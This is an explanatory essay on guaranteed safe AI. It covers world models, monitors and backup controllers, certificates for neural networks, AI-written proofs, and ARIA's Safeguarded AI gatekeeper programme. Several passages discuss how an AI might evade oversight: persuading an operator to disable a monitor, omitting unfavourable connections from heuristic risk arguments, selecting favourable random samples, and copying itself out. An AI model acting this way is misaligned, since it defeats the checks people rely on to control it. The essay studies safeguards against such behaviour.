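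### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest a *nondeterministic* model instead, which lists each person's possible actions without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to establish the safety property for every combination of these actions. The safe-distance formula for cars already works this way, since it allows for the driver ahead braking at any rate up to a limit, for any reason.

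A guarantee is harder to provide when it must cover a wider set of behaviours. For example, a town might have a million households that use 1 kW each on average at the busiest hour but have connections that can carry 10 kW.

- If every household may use anything up to its limit, the operator needs 10 GW of supply, ten times the average.
- If up to a fifth of households may act together and the rest stay at the average, the operator needs 2.8 GW.
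- If households decide independently, with a standard deviation of 2 kW each, the total has a standard deviation of only 2 MW. The operator then needs about 1.01 GW to keep the chance of a shortage below one in a million.

All three calculations are correct and differ only in what they assume about people. The cheapest one fails if a phone app starts every car charger at midnight. Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is less suited to problems where individual actions don't average out. She also rules out chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

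Nobody has a useful model of the ways people might behave when they talk to a persuasive AI. In the discussion under Ammann's essay, a critic asked how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology. Another participant suggested assuming that people are safe from any hostile message shorter than N bits, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N.

### How model errors accumulate

If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, the bound on a guarantee over n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, because the model has to be right at every step. The bound weakens as n grows. The table uses an ε of one in a million.

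| Steps | Property holds with probability of at least | Duration with one-second steps | Duration with hourly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 17 minutes | 6 weeks |
| 100,000 | 90% | 28 hours | 11 years |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 12 days | 114 years |

The 37% means that the proof no longer supports much confidence. The system may fail less than 63% of the time, since many model errors cause no accident. The formula assumes that ε stays valid at each step given that the model has been right so far. If engineers know only the overall error rate for each step, they have to add those rates, which gives a lower bound of 1 − nε. This bound is 99.9% after 1,000 steps but zero after a million.

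Model errors can easily matter more than the risk calculated in the proof. Suppose engineers use a model to prove that the blackout risk over 1,000 steps is at most one in a million. If there is about a one in a thousand chance that the model is wrong over the same period, the real bound is about one in a thousand. Proving a smaller risk within the same model would hardly lower that bound.

Engineers also need evidence for ε, and observation alone provides it slowly. By the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, showing that ε is at most one in a million takes three million steps without a discrepancy between model and reality. Whatever the length of a step, a 99.9% guarantee over a given period requires watching the model match reality for about 3,000 times that period, which is about eight years for a one-day guarantee. Showing that the model error is at most one in a million per day would take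 over 8,000 years. Engineers could watch many similar grids at once, but for very small risks they will mostly have to rely on theory.

An error rate measured during ordinary operation may also be far too low once an AI starts planning. If the model leaves out the heating of one line, that line appears to have free capacity, and a planner that compares thousands of schedules will tend to choose one that overloads it. Human operators might never have tried such a schedule.

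### Monitors, backups and short deployments

Dalrymple and colleagues would monitor the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If the monitor finds any, it disables the AI. Switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe, so a simpler and more trustworthy backup then has to bring the system to a safe state. A car's monitor should also predict when the car will leave the conditions that the model covers, and hand over control before it does.

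A monitor that catches 99 out of 100 model errors before they cause harm would cut the effective ε from one in a million to one in 100 million. The lower bound on the probability of a million steps without harm would then rise from 37% to 99%.

Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. A household that draws 12 kW immediately disproves an assumed limit of 10 kW. A wrong probability takes longer to notice. If the model assumes that a power line fails once per 1,000 hours on average and the true rate is three, there will be about three failures in that time. But even if the model were right, three or more would happen 8% of the time. A monitor also misses anything its sensors don't measure.

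Operators can approve the AI for a limited period, such as 24 hours, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Proofs over short periods are easier to find. But multiplying 365 one-day guarantees gives the same bound as one guarantee for the year, so short deployments reduce the total risk only if people use the renewals to correct the world model.

Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a conservative baseline controller. The advanced controller doesn't have to be safe in the long run, as long as it keeps the system in states from which the baseline controller can recover. If two more steps under the advanced controller would take the system out of those states, the baseline controller takes over at the next step. On the grid, the advanced controller could run lines hot as long as the baseline controller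 still had time to cut demand before any of them overheated. Engineers would still have to prove, relative to a world model, which states the baseline controller can recover from.

Run-time monitoring is useful even with the kind of guarantee the 2024 paper defines, because that guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and a monitor can check them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who was offered co-authorship of the paper but doesn't believe its core claims, calls monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". His objection is fair against anyone who promises unconditional safety, and it shows how easily the word "guaranteed" can mislead people.

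### Proving bounds instead of predicting

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with Dalrymple, host Nathan Labenz worried that a world model merely moves his uncertainty from the AI to the model. Dalrymple answered that people often mistake a world model for a simulator. He wants a model that can settle questions such as whether the probability of three hurricanes at once is provably below 1%, and doesn't expect anyone to forecast the weather 15 years ahead.

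Omohundro gives a simple example of the difference. A weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k obeys the equation m d²x/dt² = −kx, where x is its distance from the resting position. A simulator would start from an exact position and speed v and calculate the motion moment by moment. But the equation also implies that the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). If k is 200 N/m and E is at most 4 joules, the weight always stays within 20 cm of its resting position, whatever its exact starting position and speed.

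For large systems, Dalrymple wants to combine such arguments through *assume-guarantee reasoning*. One proof might establish that a transformer stays cool if its current stays below a limit, and another that the current stays below that limit if demand stays within a range. Together they show that the transformer stays cool for any demand in that range, without anyone simulating the two parts together. If the demand range also depended on the transformer staying cool, the engineers would need an extra argument to avoid circular reasoning.

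The assumptions in Dalrymple's scheme are explicit scientific models, but the proofs can use neural networks. For example, a network might propose a solution to the equations of fluid flow, which are very hard to solve. A checker can substitute the proposed solution into the equations and measure the mismatch. But small errors grow in turbulent flow, so the proof also needs a limit on that growth.

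Dalrymple expects that people can audit the assumptions because successful scientific theories have usually been simple, unlike engineering designs such as a graphics chip, which has billions of components. He still thinks the audit could take thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI. At the time of the interview, the work was almost entirely theoretical, and he expected ARIA's first useful modelling tools at the end of 2027.

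### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal methods won't give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Omohundro replied at length in the comments, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers several of the points.

Dickson's first premise is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. NASA engineers used a formal tool to check the design of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof covered errors in the digital design, but not defective transistors or the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the failure risk to software. Dickson concludes that people can at best get guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods.

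Omohundro pointed to the world's five million bridges, some of which have stood for centuries. Engineers build them from models whose limits they know, and an AI could prove that a new design follows the same rules. Another commenter objected that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that someone could follow every rule and still make a bridge collapse on purpose. Omohundro agreed that current practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. The bridge example is a good answer to Dickson's claim about short periods, but it doesn't show that a model is safe from an AI that searches for gaps in the model.

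The Rowhammer attack on computer memory exploits a gap between a model and the physical system. In the usual digital model, a bit changes only when a program writes to it. But a program can read certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof about the digital model would still be correct, but it would not prevent the attack.

Dickson's second premise is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. He argues that scientists would have to simulate whole human bodies for years to predict precisely what a new virus would do. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

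Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need this precision. Scientists could show that a virus can't infect people by checking whether any of its proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, could let it in. They would need to model only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't cover another danger Dickson mentions, that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. Ammann concedes that her wider plan for biological defence is too hard for current capabilities.

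Omohundro would avoid the modelling problem by having synthesisers make only sequences that a biosafety board had approved. This turns the rule about harm back into a rule about outputs. He wrote that he and his co-authors weren't proposing an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe. But one example in their 2024 paper is an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a limit. Dickson therefore read that paper correctly, although Omohundro's list of approved sequences is more practical.

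The third premise concerns measurement. Even a perfect model needs data about the starting state, and that can be a lot of data. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't provide. Ammann answers that a model that works with ranges of values doesn't need complete data about the starting state.

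Fourth, Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but not to transform modelling until it is superhuman, by which time he thinks it would be too late. Experts have already spent millions of hours on these modelling problems, and he doubts that adding many AI systems of expert ability would quickly solve them. This argument is less convincing for a power grid, where much of the work is assembling equations engineers already have.

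However, he looks largely right about timing. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) starts from Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that his method would have needed to be ready by then to prevent the deployment of an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

Dickson's last premise is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann's answer relies on cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

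### Whether known physics is enough

Omohundro argues that physics already has the theory needed to model the world for this purpose. Citing the physicist Sean Carroll, he says that current theory accurately predicts every experiment at energies below 10¹¹ electron volts and in gravity weaker than that near a black hole. A commenter replied that nobody can calculate what the theory implies for turbulence or ordinary manufacturing, so nobody would notice if it were wrong there. The objection about calculation is reasonable, but Omohundro is probably right that an AI won't soon find an unknown force to exploit. Engineers are much more likely to be wrong about the condition of a cable or the habits of its users than about fundamental physics.

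Whether ranges can make up for missing data depends on how uncertainty changes over time. Suppose engineers know a transformer's temperature only to within 20°C, but the effect of any difference in starting temperature halves every hour. After five hours, the uncertainty from the starting temperature is below 1°C. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows. If an error doubles every day, an uncertainty of 0.1°C exceeds 100°C after ten days, and the range is useless unless something else limits it, as energy does for the spring. Ammann therefore recommends the approach for well-understood domains where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

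Biology and human behaviour are harder to model because scientists often don't know which range to use. An engineer can look up the highest current that a cable carries safely, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much persuasion a person can resist. A range wide enough to be certain of being correct would rule out nearly every conversation.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general argument for optimism. Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which requires predicting the world well, so accurate enough world models should be possible. But a guarantee has to cover every plan that the verifier might approve, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

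Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann replies to this kind of objection that many narrow applications could add up, and that secure power, water and transport systems would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. This is a good reason to model infrastructure, but the guarantee wouldn't cover the people who run it. A model of the grid won't predict what happens if a chatbot persuades an operator to switch off the monitor.

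## Proving that a system stays within the limit

Once engineers have a specification and a world model, the verifier has to establish whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels by how strong a guarantee each provides.

| Levels | Method | What the operator of a grid controller learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
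| 1–5 | Tests, from improvised ones to automated searches that also examine the AI's internal states | Which failures the tests found |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | Which failures it has found so far |
| 8 | A search with a formula for how much it has covered | How much remains unchecked |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero | The risk is no higher than the bound, relative to the world model |
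| 10 | A Level 9 guarantee with a proof short enough for people to read | The bound, and why it holds |

Dalrymple and colleagues hold that only Levels 8 to 10 provide strong guarantees. Suppose the world model allows a trillion equally likely situations. A Level 5 search looks for failures, so the situations it tries are not a random sample, and even a billion tests without a failure put no limit on the risk in the others. A Level 7 search would eventually reach every situation, but the operator may have to decide before it finishes. At Level 8, the operator might learn that the search has covered 99.9% of the situations without a failure, so the risk is at most 0.1%. To meet a limit of one in a million, the search would have to cover all but a million situations. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser and also includes Levels 6 and 7.

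Few proofs about an AI system will be short enough for Level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people can rely on a small proof checker instead of reading the proof, however long it is.

### A certificate for a fault counter

Some certificates are simple enough to follow completely. Suppose a machine counts its unresolved faults, starting at 1. At each step the counter rises by one with probability 0.3 or falls by one with probability 0.7. At 0 the machine stops safely, and at 10 it fails. An engineer can limit the chance of failure by finding a function V that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

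- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any other state, the average value of V after one step is no higher than its present value.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start. If we ran a million copies of the machine and froze each one when it failed, the average of V over all the copies would begin at the starting value and, apart from chance fluctuations, never rise. Each failed copy would add at least 1 to the total, and no copy would subtract anything, so the share of failed copies couldn't exceed the average, and therefore couldn't exceed the starting value.

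For the fault counter, V(x) = (7/3)^(x−10) works. It equals 1 when x is 10. A rise in the counter multiplies V by 7/3 and a fall multiplies it by 3/7, so the average factor is

0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

V stays the same on average, which the third condition allows. It starts at (7/3)⁻⁹, or about 0.0005, so the machine fails at most about once in 2,000 runs. The true probability of failure is about 0.0003. The bound is higher because V is slightly above zero even at the safe stop.

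Mathematicians call a process whose average never rises a supermartingale, and the bound follows from Ville's inequality. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, explain that the method is appealing because it reduces a claim about the system's whole future to a condition on single steps. A program can check the fault counter's certificate by computing nine short sums, one for each state from 1 to 9, and the bound then holds however long the machine runs.

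Other conditions prove other properties, such as that a system will eventually reach a target. In an example from the same paper, with metres added here as the unit, a robot starts 10 metres from its target and stops once it is within 1 metre. At each step it moves a centimetre forward with probability 3/4 or a centimetre back with probability 1/4. Its distance from the target shrinks by half a centimetre per step on average, which proves that it will arrive with probability 1, after an average of 1,800 steps.

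### When the model's numbers are wrong

The bound for the fault counter assumes that the counter rises with probability 0.3. If the probability is really 0.35, the same method gives the function (13/7)^(x−10) and a bound of about 0.004. The exact chance of failure is then about 0.0018, more than three times the limit in the first certificate, whose proof is valid but assumes the wrong probability.

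An engineer who knows only that the probability is at most 0.35 can use the second function for every case, because the function falls on average at any lower probability. Mallik and Žikelić (2026) automate this kind of argument in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*. They treat an unknown quantity, such as a failure rate, as a part of the system's state that never changes, so one certificate can cover a range of values. So far they have tested the method on random walks not much more complicated than the fault counter.

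Giacobbe and colleagues instead test the certificate while the system runs. Their monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets against the third condition. As long as the condition holds, no betting strategy can make money on average, so by Ville's inequality a monitor that sounds the alarm at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

But detection can be slow. If the fault counter rises with probability 0.35 instead of 0.3, a monitor with the ideal stake takes about 800 steps to detect the change, or about 240 runs of the machine. By then, the chance that the machine has failed at least once is about one in three.

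### Training networks to supply certificates

The function for the fault counter comes from a textbook formula, but nobody has such a formula for most robots or aircraft. Researchers therefore train neural networks to serve as V. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the usual procedure:

1. A learner trains a network on a sample of states and penalises it wherever it breaks the conditions.
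2. A solver searches the entire state space, using the full model of the system, for any state where the network still breaks them.
3. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

Nobody has to trust the training, because the solver checks the result. Researchers can also train a controller and its certificate together, which is often easier than finding a certificate for a controller designed without one in mind.

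The solver is the bottleneck. Abate describes an "acute need for scalable solutions" and mentions one project that replaced the solver with a statistical guarantee based on the training samples. This is faster, but the certificate then holds only with a stated confidence. In the main annual competition for verifying neural networks, the certificates have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They concern systems with two to six state variables, while a regional power grid has thousands.

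### The largest networks verified so far

A network that controls or recognises something is usually much larger than one that serves as a certificate. Verifiers typically calculate the range of outputs that a network could produce from a given range of inputs. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the difference between two neurons that both equal x. A crude verifier treats the neurons separately and calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Better tools express each neuron's limits as formulas in x, which cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

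If the limits are still too loose, the tools split the problem into cases. The most common type of neuron outputs either its input or zero, which gives two cases per neuron. A network with 300 such neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so a good tool has to finish after splitting only a few neurons.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed in July 2026. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, on five of the problem sets.

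| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 of 18 proved |
| Power grid scheduler | 4,000–680,000 | Physical limits hold within a tolerance | 62 proved, 6 refuted, 1 undecided |
| Small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 of 200 proved |
| Aircraft collision adviser | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
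| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Rewordings get the same label | 418 proved, 662 refuted |

The tools have improved. Some of the collision-adviser problems once took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The grid results are also encouraging for the kind of system this approach suits best. The networks predict generator settings, and the properties include line limits and voltages. However, the researchers who supplied the problems concede that the changes in demand they test don't exactly match physical laws.

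VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, but the properties proved about it are limited. Each proof covers one photograph and a set of small changes to its pixels, sometimes to a single pixel, and does not extend to other photographs. Nobody has proved that VGGNet16 recognises dogs, because there is no formal definition of a picture of a dog.

A verifier also can't prove a property that is false. The sentence filters were meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Their developers had trained them to be robust, but the tools still refuted 61% of the properties. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition labels 84% of a standard set of small images correctly, and its robustness to pixel changes of a given size can be proved for 66%. A network of the same design trained for changes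 four times as large labels 57% correctly, and its robustness can be proved for 35%.

### Mistakes in the verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An unfinished prototype gave 955 such answers, but the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and even the winner gave one. On the vision transformers, a tool that finished tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. It may have found a better method, or it may be faulty. The results don't show which, because the people who set the problems had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, which would expose a faulty tool.

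The runner-up, Vibecheck, is "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote its code, and it made no detected errors. This is a good result for AI programming, but it also shows why operators need more than a verifier's yes-or-no answer, since soon nobody may have read the verifier's code either. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

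Rounding creates another gap, because many verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round the numbers in ways that vary with the hardware and software. A counterexample that barely violates a property on one machine may not violate it on another.

### The gap to frontier language models

Language models are *transformers*, networks that repeatedly compare the words of a text with one another. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that verification of transformers "still remains at a very early stage". One reason is that these comparisons multiply two uncertain numbers. If both lie between 0 and 1, a verifier can safely use either number as an upper limit on their product. For 0.9 and 0.1, whose product is 0.09, the first number gives a limit of 0.9 and the second a much closer limit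 of 0.1. For other values, the first is closer. Liu and colleagues found a way to combine the two limits that existing tools can handle, and it gave more precise results on most of their 1,400 test problems. The models they tested were small classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 paper, covers models up to the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The researchers checked whether GPT-2's next word stayed the same when they made tiny changes to the numbers that represent an eight-token input. Their method estimates the effect of a change and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. It is not strictly a proof, because they chose the factor by testing when wrong certifications disappeared. With a factor of 2, they found no wrong certifications in 450 trials. At one size of change, this stricter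 factor cut the share of certified cases from 54% to 40%.

For a single prompt, a verifier can also explore a language model's possible answers word by word and add up their probabilities. Suppose complete, acceptable answers account for 95% of the probability, and beginnings that already break a rule account for 1%. The remaining 4% is unexplored, so the chance of breaking the rule is between 1% and 5%. *BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds of this kind, which are certain rather than statistical. But the bound covers only that prompt, and a program must be able to recognise when an answer breaks the rule.

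Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Faster verification tools may narrow this gap. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests another approach, relating transformers to simpler machines with a well-developed theory. Neither approach would formally define "never helps anyone plan an attack", so for general assistants the lack of a formal definition may be a bigger obstacle than network size.

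### Proofs written by AI

AI has made much faster progress on proofs about ordinary software, where engineers can often state precisely the property to be proved. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny's solver fills in much of the proof automatically, while in Lean the models had to write most of it themselves.

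Proofs about existing systems are harder because they depend on thousands of earlier definitions and results. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tests a language model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single computer, on 660 theorems from the proof of seL4, an operating-system core that experts spent years verifying. The model proved 52% of them, compared with 27% in earlier attempts. Other researchers are working on how an AI should recover from failed attempts. *VeruSteer* (2026), for example, is about learning which part of a Verus proof to repair next.

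These scores probably understate what the best systems can do now. The Vericoding results date from September 2025, and Hickey's AI agents have since produced a verified compiler.

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) solved 88% of PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition, with proofs that Lean accepted. It solved 80% of a set of graduate-level problems and 33% of a set of doctoral-level problems.

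On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results from an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes an attack, and three support the security of some lattice systems. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that Lean has checked the proofs.

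The attack shows how a correct theorem can still be easy to misread. The theorem proves that as the keys of certain codes get longer, the computation a quantum computer needs to break them grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. It doesn't follow that anyone can break the codes in use. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers found that the attack currently needs "vastly more computation" than older attacks on the US standards, and even those older attacks are far from practical. The group expects improvements but can't yet tell whether they will threaten the standards.

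*AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a post on the blog Number 10, says that a correct Lean proof doesn't show that the Lean theorem is equivalent to every claim in the published papers. The post links to a file on "departures" that Anthropic keeps alongside the proofs.

### From finding proofs to stating theorems

In mathematics and much ordinary software, the difficulty has largely moved from finding a proof to stating the right theorem. AI systems can now write proofs faster than people can review what they prove, and *Paper2Lean* showed that a fully proved statement may not match the original. A stronger prover makes this problem worse in one respect. Engineers often notice that a rule is badly worded because the proof fails, and a stronger prover can prove such a rule where a weaker one would have got stuck.

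Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training a translator and a prover together. If the prover can prove a formal statement, and the statement is as useful for proving other results as the informal original, the system treats it as a correct translation and learns from it. This test is reasonable in mathematics, where later theorems build on earlier ones and a wrong definition tends to make later proofs fail. It is much weaker for a safety rule, which usually comes at the end of a chain of reasoning. If engineers define a blackout wrongly and derive nothing further from the definition, no failed proof will reveal the mistake.

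They also suggested isolating the prover from the outside world by training it only on mathematics and computer science and restricting its actions to steps in a theorem prover. This would limit what a dangerous prover could do. However, an AI with no training on electricity can't warn engineers that their theorem leaves out overheated lines, so someone else would have to check the theorem's statement.

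There has been much less progress on proving that neural networks stay within a limit. Even an AI that is brilliant at mathematics can't prove that a sentence filter handles every rewording if the filter fails on some. A true property may also have no proof short enough to find, because a trained network has no obvious structure that would let a prover avoid checking an enormous number of cases. Better provers might help by designing systems that are easier to verify, or by replacing parts of a network with ordinary code.

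Security experts seem most interested in claims about the software around an AI. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked formal verification of security properties as the ninth most important priority. The paper's example is a mechanism that provably prevents "unauthorized exfiltration", such as an AI copying itself to an outside computer. Engineers can state much of this requirement as a rule about which data may leave which machine, without describing the AI's reasoning.

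### Estimates without proof

For systems too large to verify, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, has proposed settling for an estimate backed by an explicit argument. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the idea. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless they know of a connection, and these estimates are often good even when nobody can prove them. The researchers want an algorithm that does this systematically and revises its estimate whenever someone points out a connection. They call the algorithm's inputs *heuristic arguments*.

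Suppose a network does something dangerous only when ten internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in ten. A proof that uses only these figures can't give a bound below one in ten, because the conditions might always occur together. A heuristic argument that treats them as independent gives an estimate of one in ten billion. If someone then shows that two of the conditions always coincide, the estimate rises to one in a billion.

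Unlike a sound bound, a heuristic estimate can be too low. The FAA makes the opposite presumption about aircraft failures, for good reason. The case for heuristic arguments is that no useful sound bound exists for a frontier model, while a careful estimate could at least account for how the model works inside and might cover failures too rare for testers to find. Under the 2024 definition, such an estimate would count as a guarantee only if "other comparable assurance" includes it.

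Wu and Hilton, also at the Alignment Research Center, tested a related idea in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They tried to estimate how often random inputs would make transformers with one, two or four layers produce a particular next word, with true probabilities as low as one in a billion. One group of methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated to the rare cases. Another, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the word more likely and corrected for having oversampled them. Both beat ordinary random sampling, but importance sampling, which relies less on understanding the model's internals, did better.

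The results are a modest start, on models far smaller than those people want to assess. Heuristic estimates are also easier to manipulate than proofs. An AI trained to get its plans approved could report every connection that lowers the estimated risk and omit those that raise it. A proof checker rejects an argument with a missing step, but no program can yet detect when a heuristic argument is missing an important connection.

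## The Safeguarded AI programme: approving only verified outputs

A *gatekeeper* is a system that lets an AI's output take effect only after a verifier has approved it. Dalrymple built ARIA's £59 million research programme, Safeguarded AI, around this idea. He compares an unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use safely inside a containment vessel.

### The original workflow

On a power grid, the workflow in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the programme would go roughly like this:

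1. Engineers and AI assistants write a world model of the grid and a specification that limits the risk of a blackout. The engineers audit both.
2. Developers adapt a general AI model into a controller that is easy to verify. During training, they can exclude any action that the verifier would reject.
3. A second version of the AI model searches for a proof that the controller keeps the risk within the limit, and produces a certificate.
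4. The gatekeeper checks the certificate with a proof checker that people have formally verified. If the check fails, the developers change the controller or the proof and try again.
5. The operator runs the controller for a limited time. A monitor compares the sensor readings with the world model, and a backup controller takes over if the verifier can no longer approve the main one.

Engineers can write the specification to limit only the harm that the AI adds. In Dalrymple's example, it limits the chance that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Customers who would have lost power in a storm anyway don't count against the controller. But if the AI is the only thing balancing the grid, doing nothing would cut everyone's power, so hardly any mistake would count as harm. The engineers would instead have to compare the AI with the controller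 it replaces.

Dalrymple also allowed for evidence weaker than a proof. An AI could estimate the risk by random sampling and submit a full record of the calculation. The checker would confirm that the random choices match a public source of random numbers, so the AI could not pick a sample that happens to understate the risk. Suppose the true risk of a blackout is one in 1,000 per scenario. A sample of 3,000 scenarios will contain no blackout about 5% of the time, so an AI that could draw 100 samples in secret would have about five without a blackout to choose from.

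### Three parts of the programme

Dalrymple designed each part to answer a particular doubt:

- *Scaffolding* was for people who doubt that anyone can formally specify safety in the real world. Its teams would build a modelling language, a proof checker, and tools for experts who aren't mathematicians.
- *Machine learning* was for people who doubt that a provably safe AI could compete with an ordinary one. Its team would train a controller that has proven risk limits and also outperforms uncertified controllers in simulation.
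- *Applications* was for people who doubt that anyone would use such a system. Its teams would get an organisation to run one in practice.

ARIA set aside £18 million for the machine learning part. It planned to spend another £14.2 million on the software platform and the tools for human users, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

The scaffolding was to be open source, partly so that rival developers could check each other's certificates. Dalrymple wanted a single, highly secure British institution to do the machine learning, because a method that makes an AI follow any specification would also make it follow a harmful one.

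He looked for applications that are difficult mainly because they have many moving parts. Scientists should already understand the process, and small differences in the starting conditions shouldn't make the predictions unreliable. The problem should also come in different sizes, from almost trivial to beyond existing methods, so that researchers can see how far a new method gets. A power grid meets these criteria well. Engineers could start with three generators and work up to a whole country, comparing their results at each size with those from the software that operators use today.

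### Results from the application projects

In April 2025, nine research teams were starting work on applications, with two of the projects led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In this first phase, the teams had to find out what users need, collect data and write models by hand, because the programme's own tools didn't exist yet.

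ARIA has described one project, on drug supply chains, in some detail. The start-up HASH leads it. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models, and picked out the most promising uses for verified AI. It is now working with companies to test some of them. ARIA's account doesn't give figures for money saved or medicines delivered, so it doesn't show that the approach works better than current practice.

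HASH also develops Petrinaut, an editor for *Petri nets*, according to a 2026 post by its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places. A token could stand for a batch of vaccine, and the places for a factory, a cold store and a lorry. The step "load the lorry" can happen only when every place it draws on has a token, for example one for a batch and one for a free refrigerated lorry. A verifier can check whether any sequence of steps would put a batch into a lorry without refrigeration.

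ARIA had planned a second phase for physical systems such as grids and supply chains, but it dropped the call for proposals. The first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few. One of the programme's original questions, whether a gatekeeper can help run a real grid better than existing methods, therefore remains open.

### Why ARIA cancelled the machine learning part

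In November 2025, ARIA was about to close applications for the £18 million award. It had already offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He thought many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that he would probably choose no team. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop right away, so they stopped.

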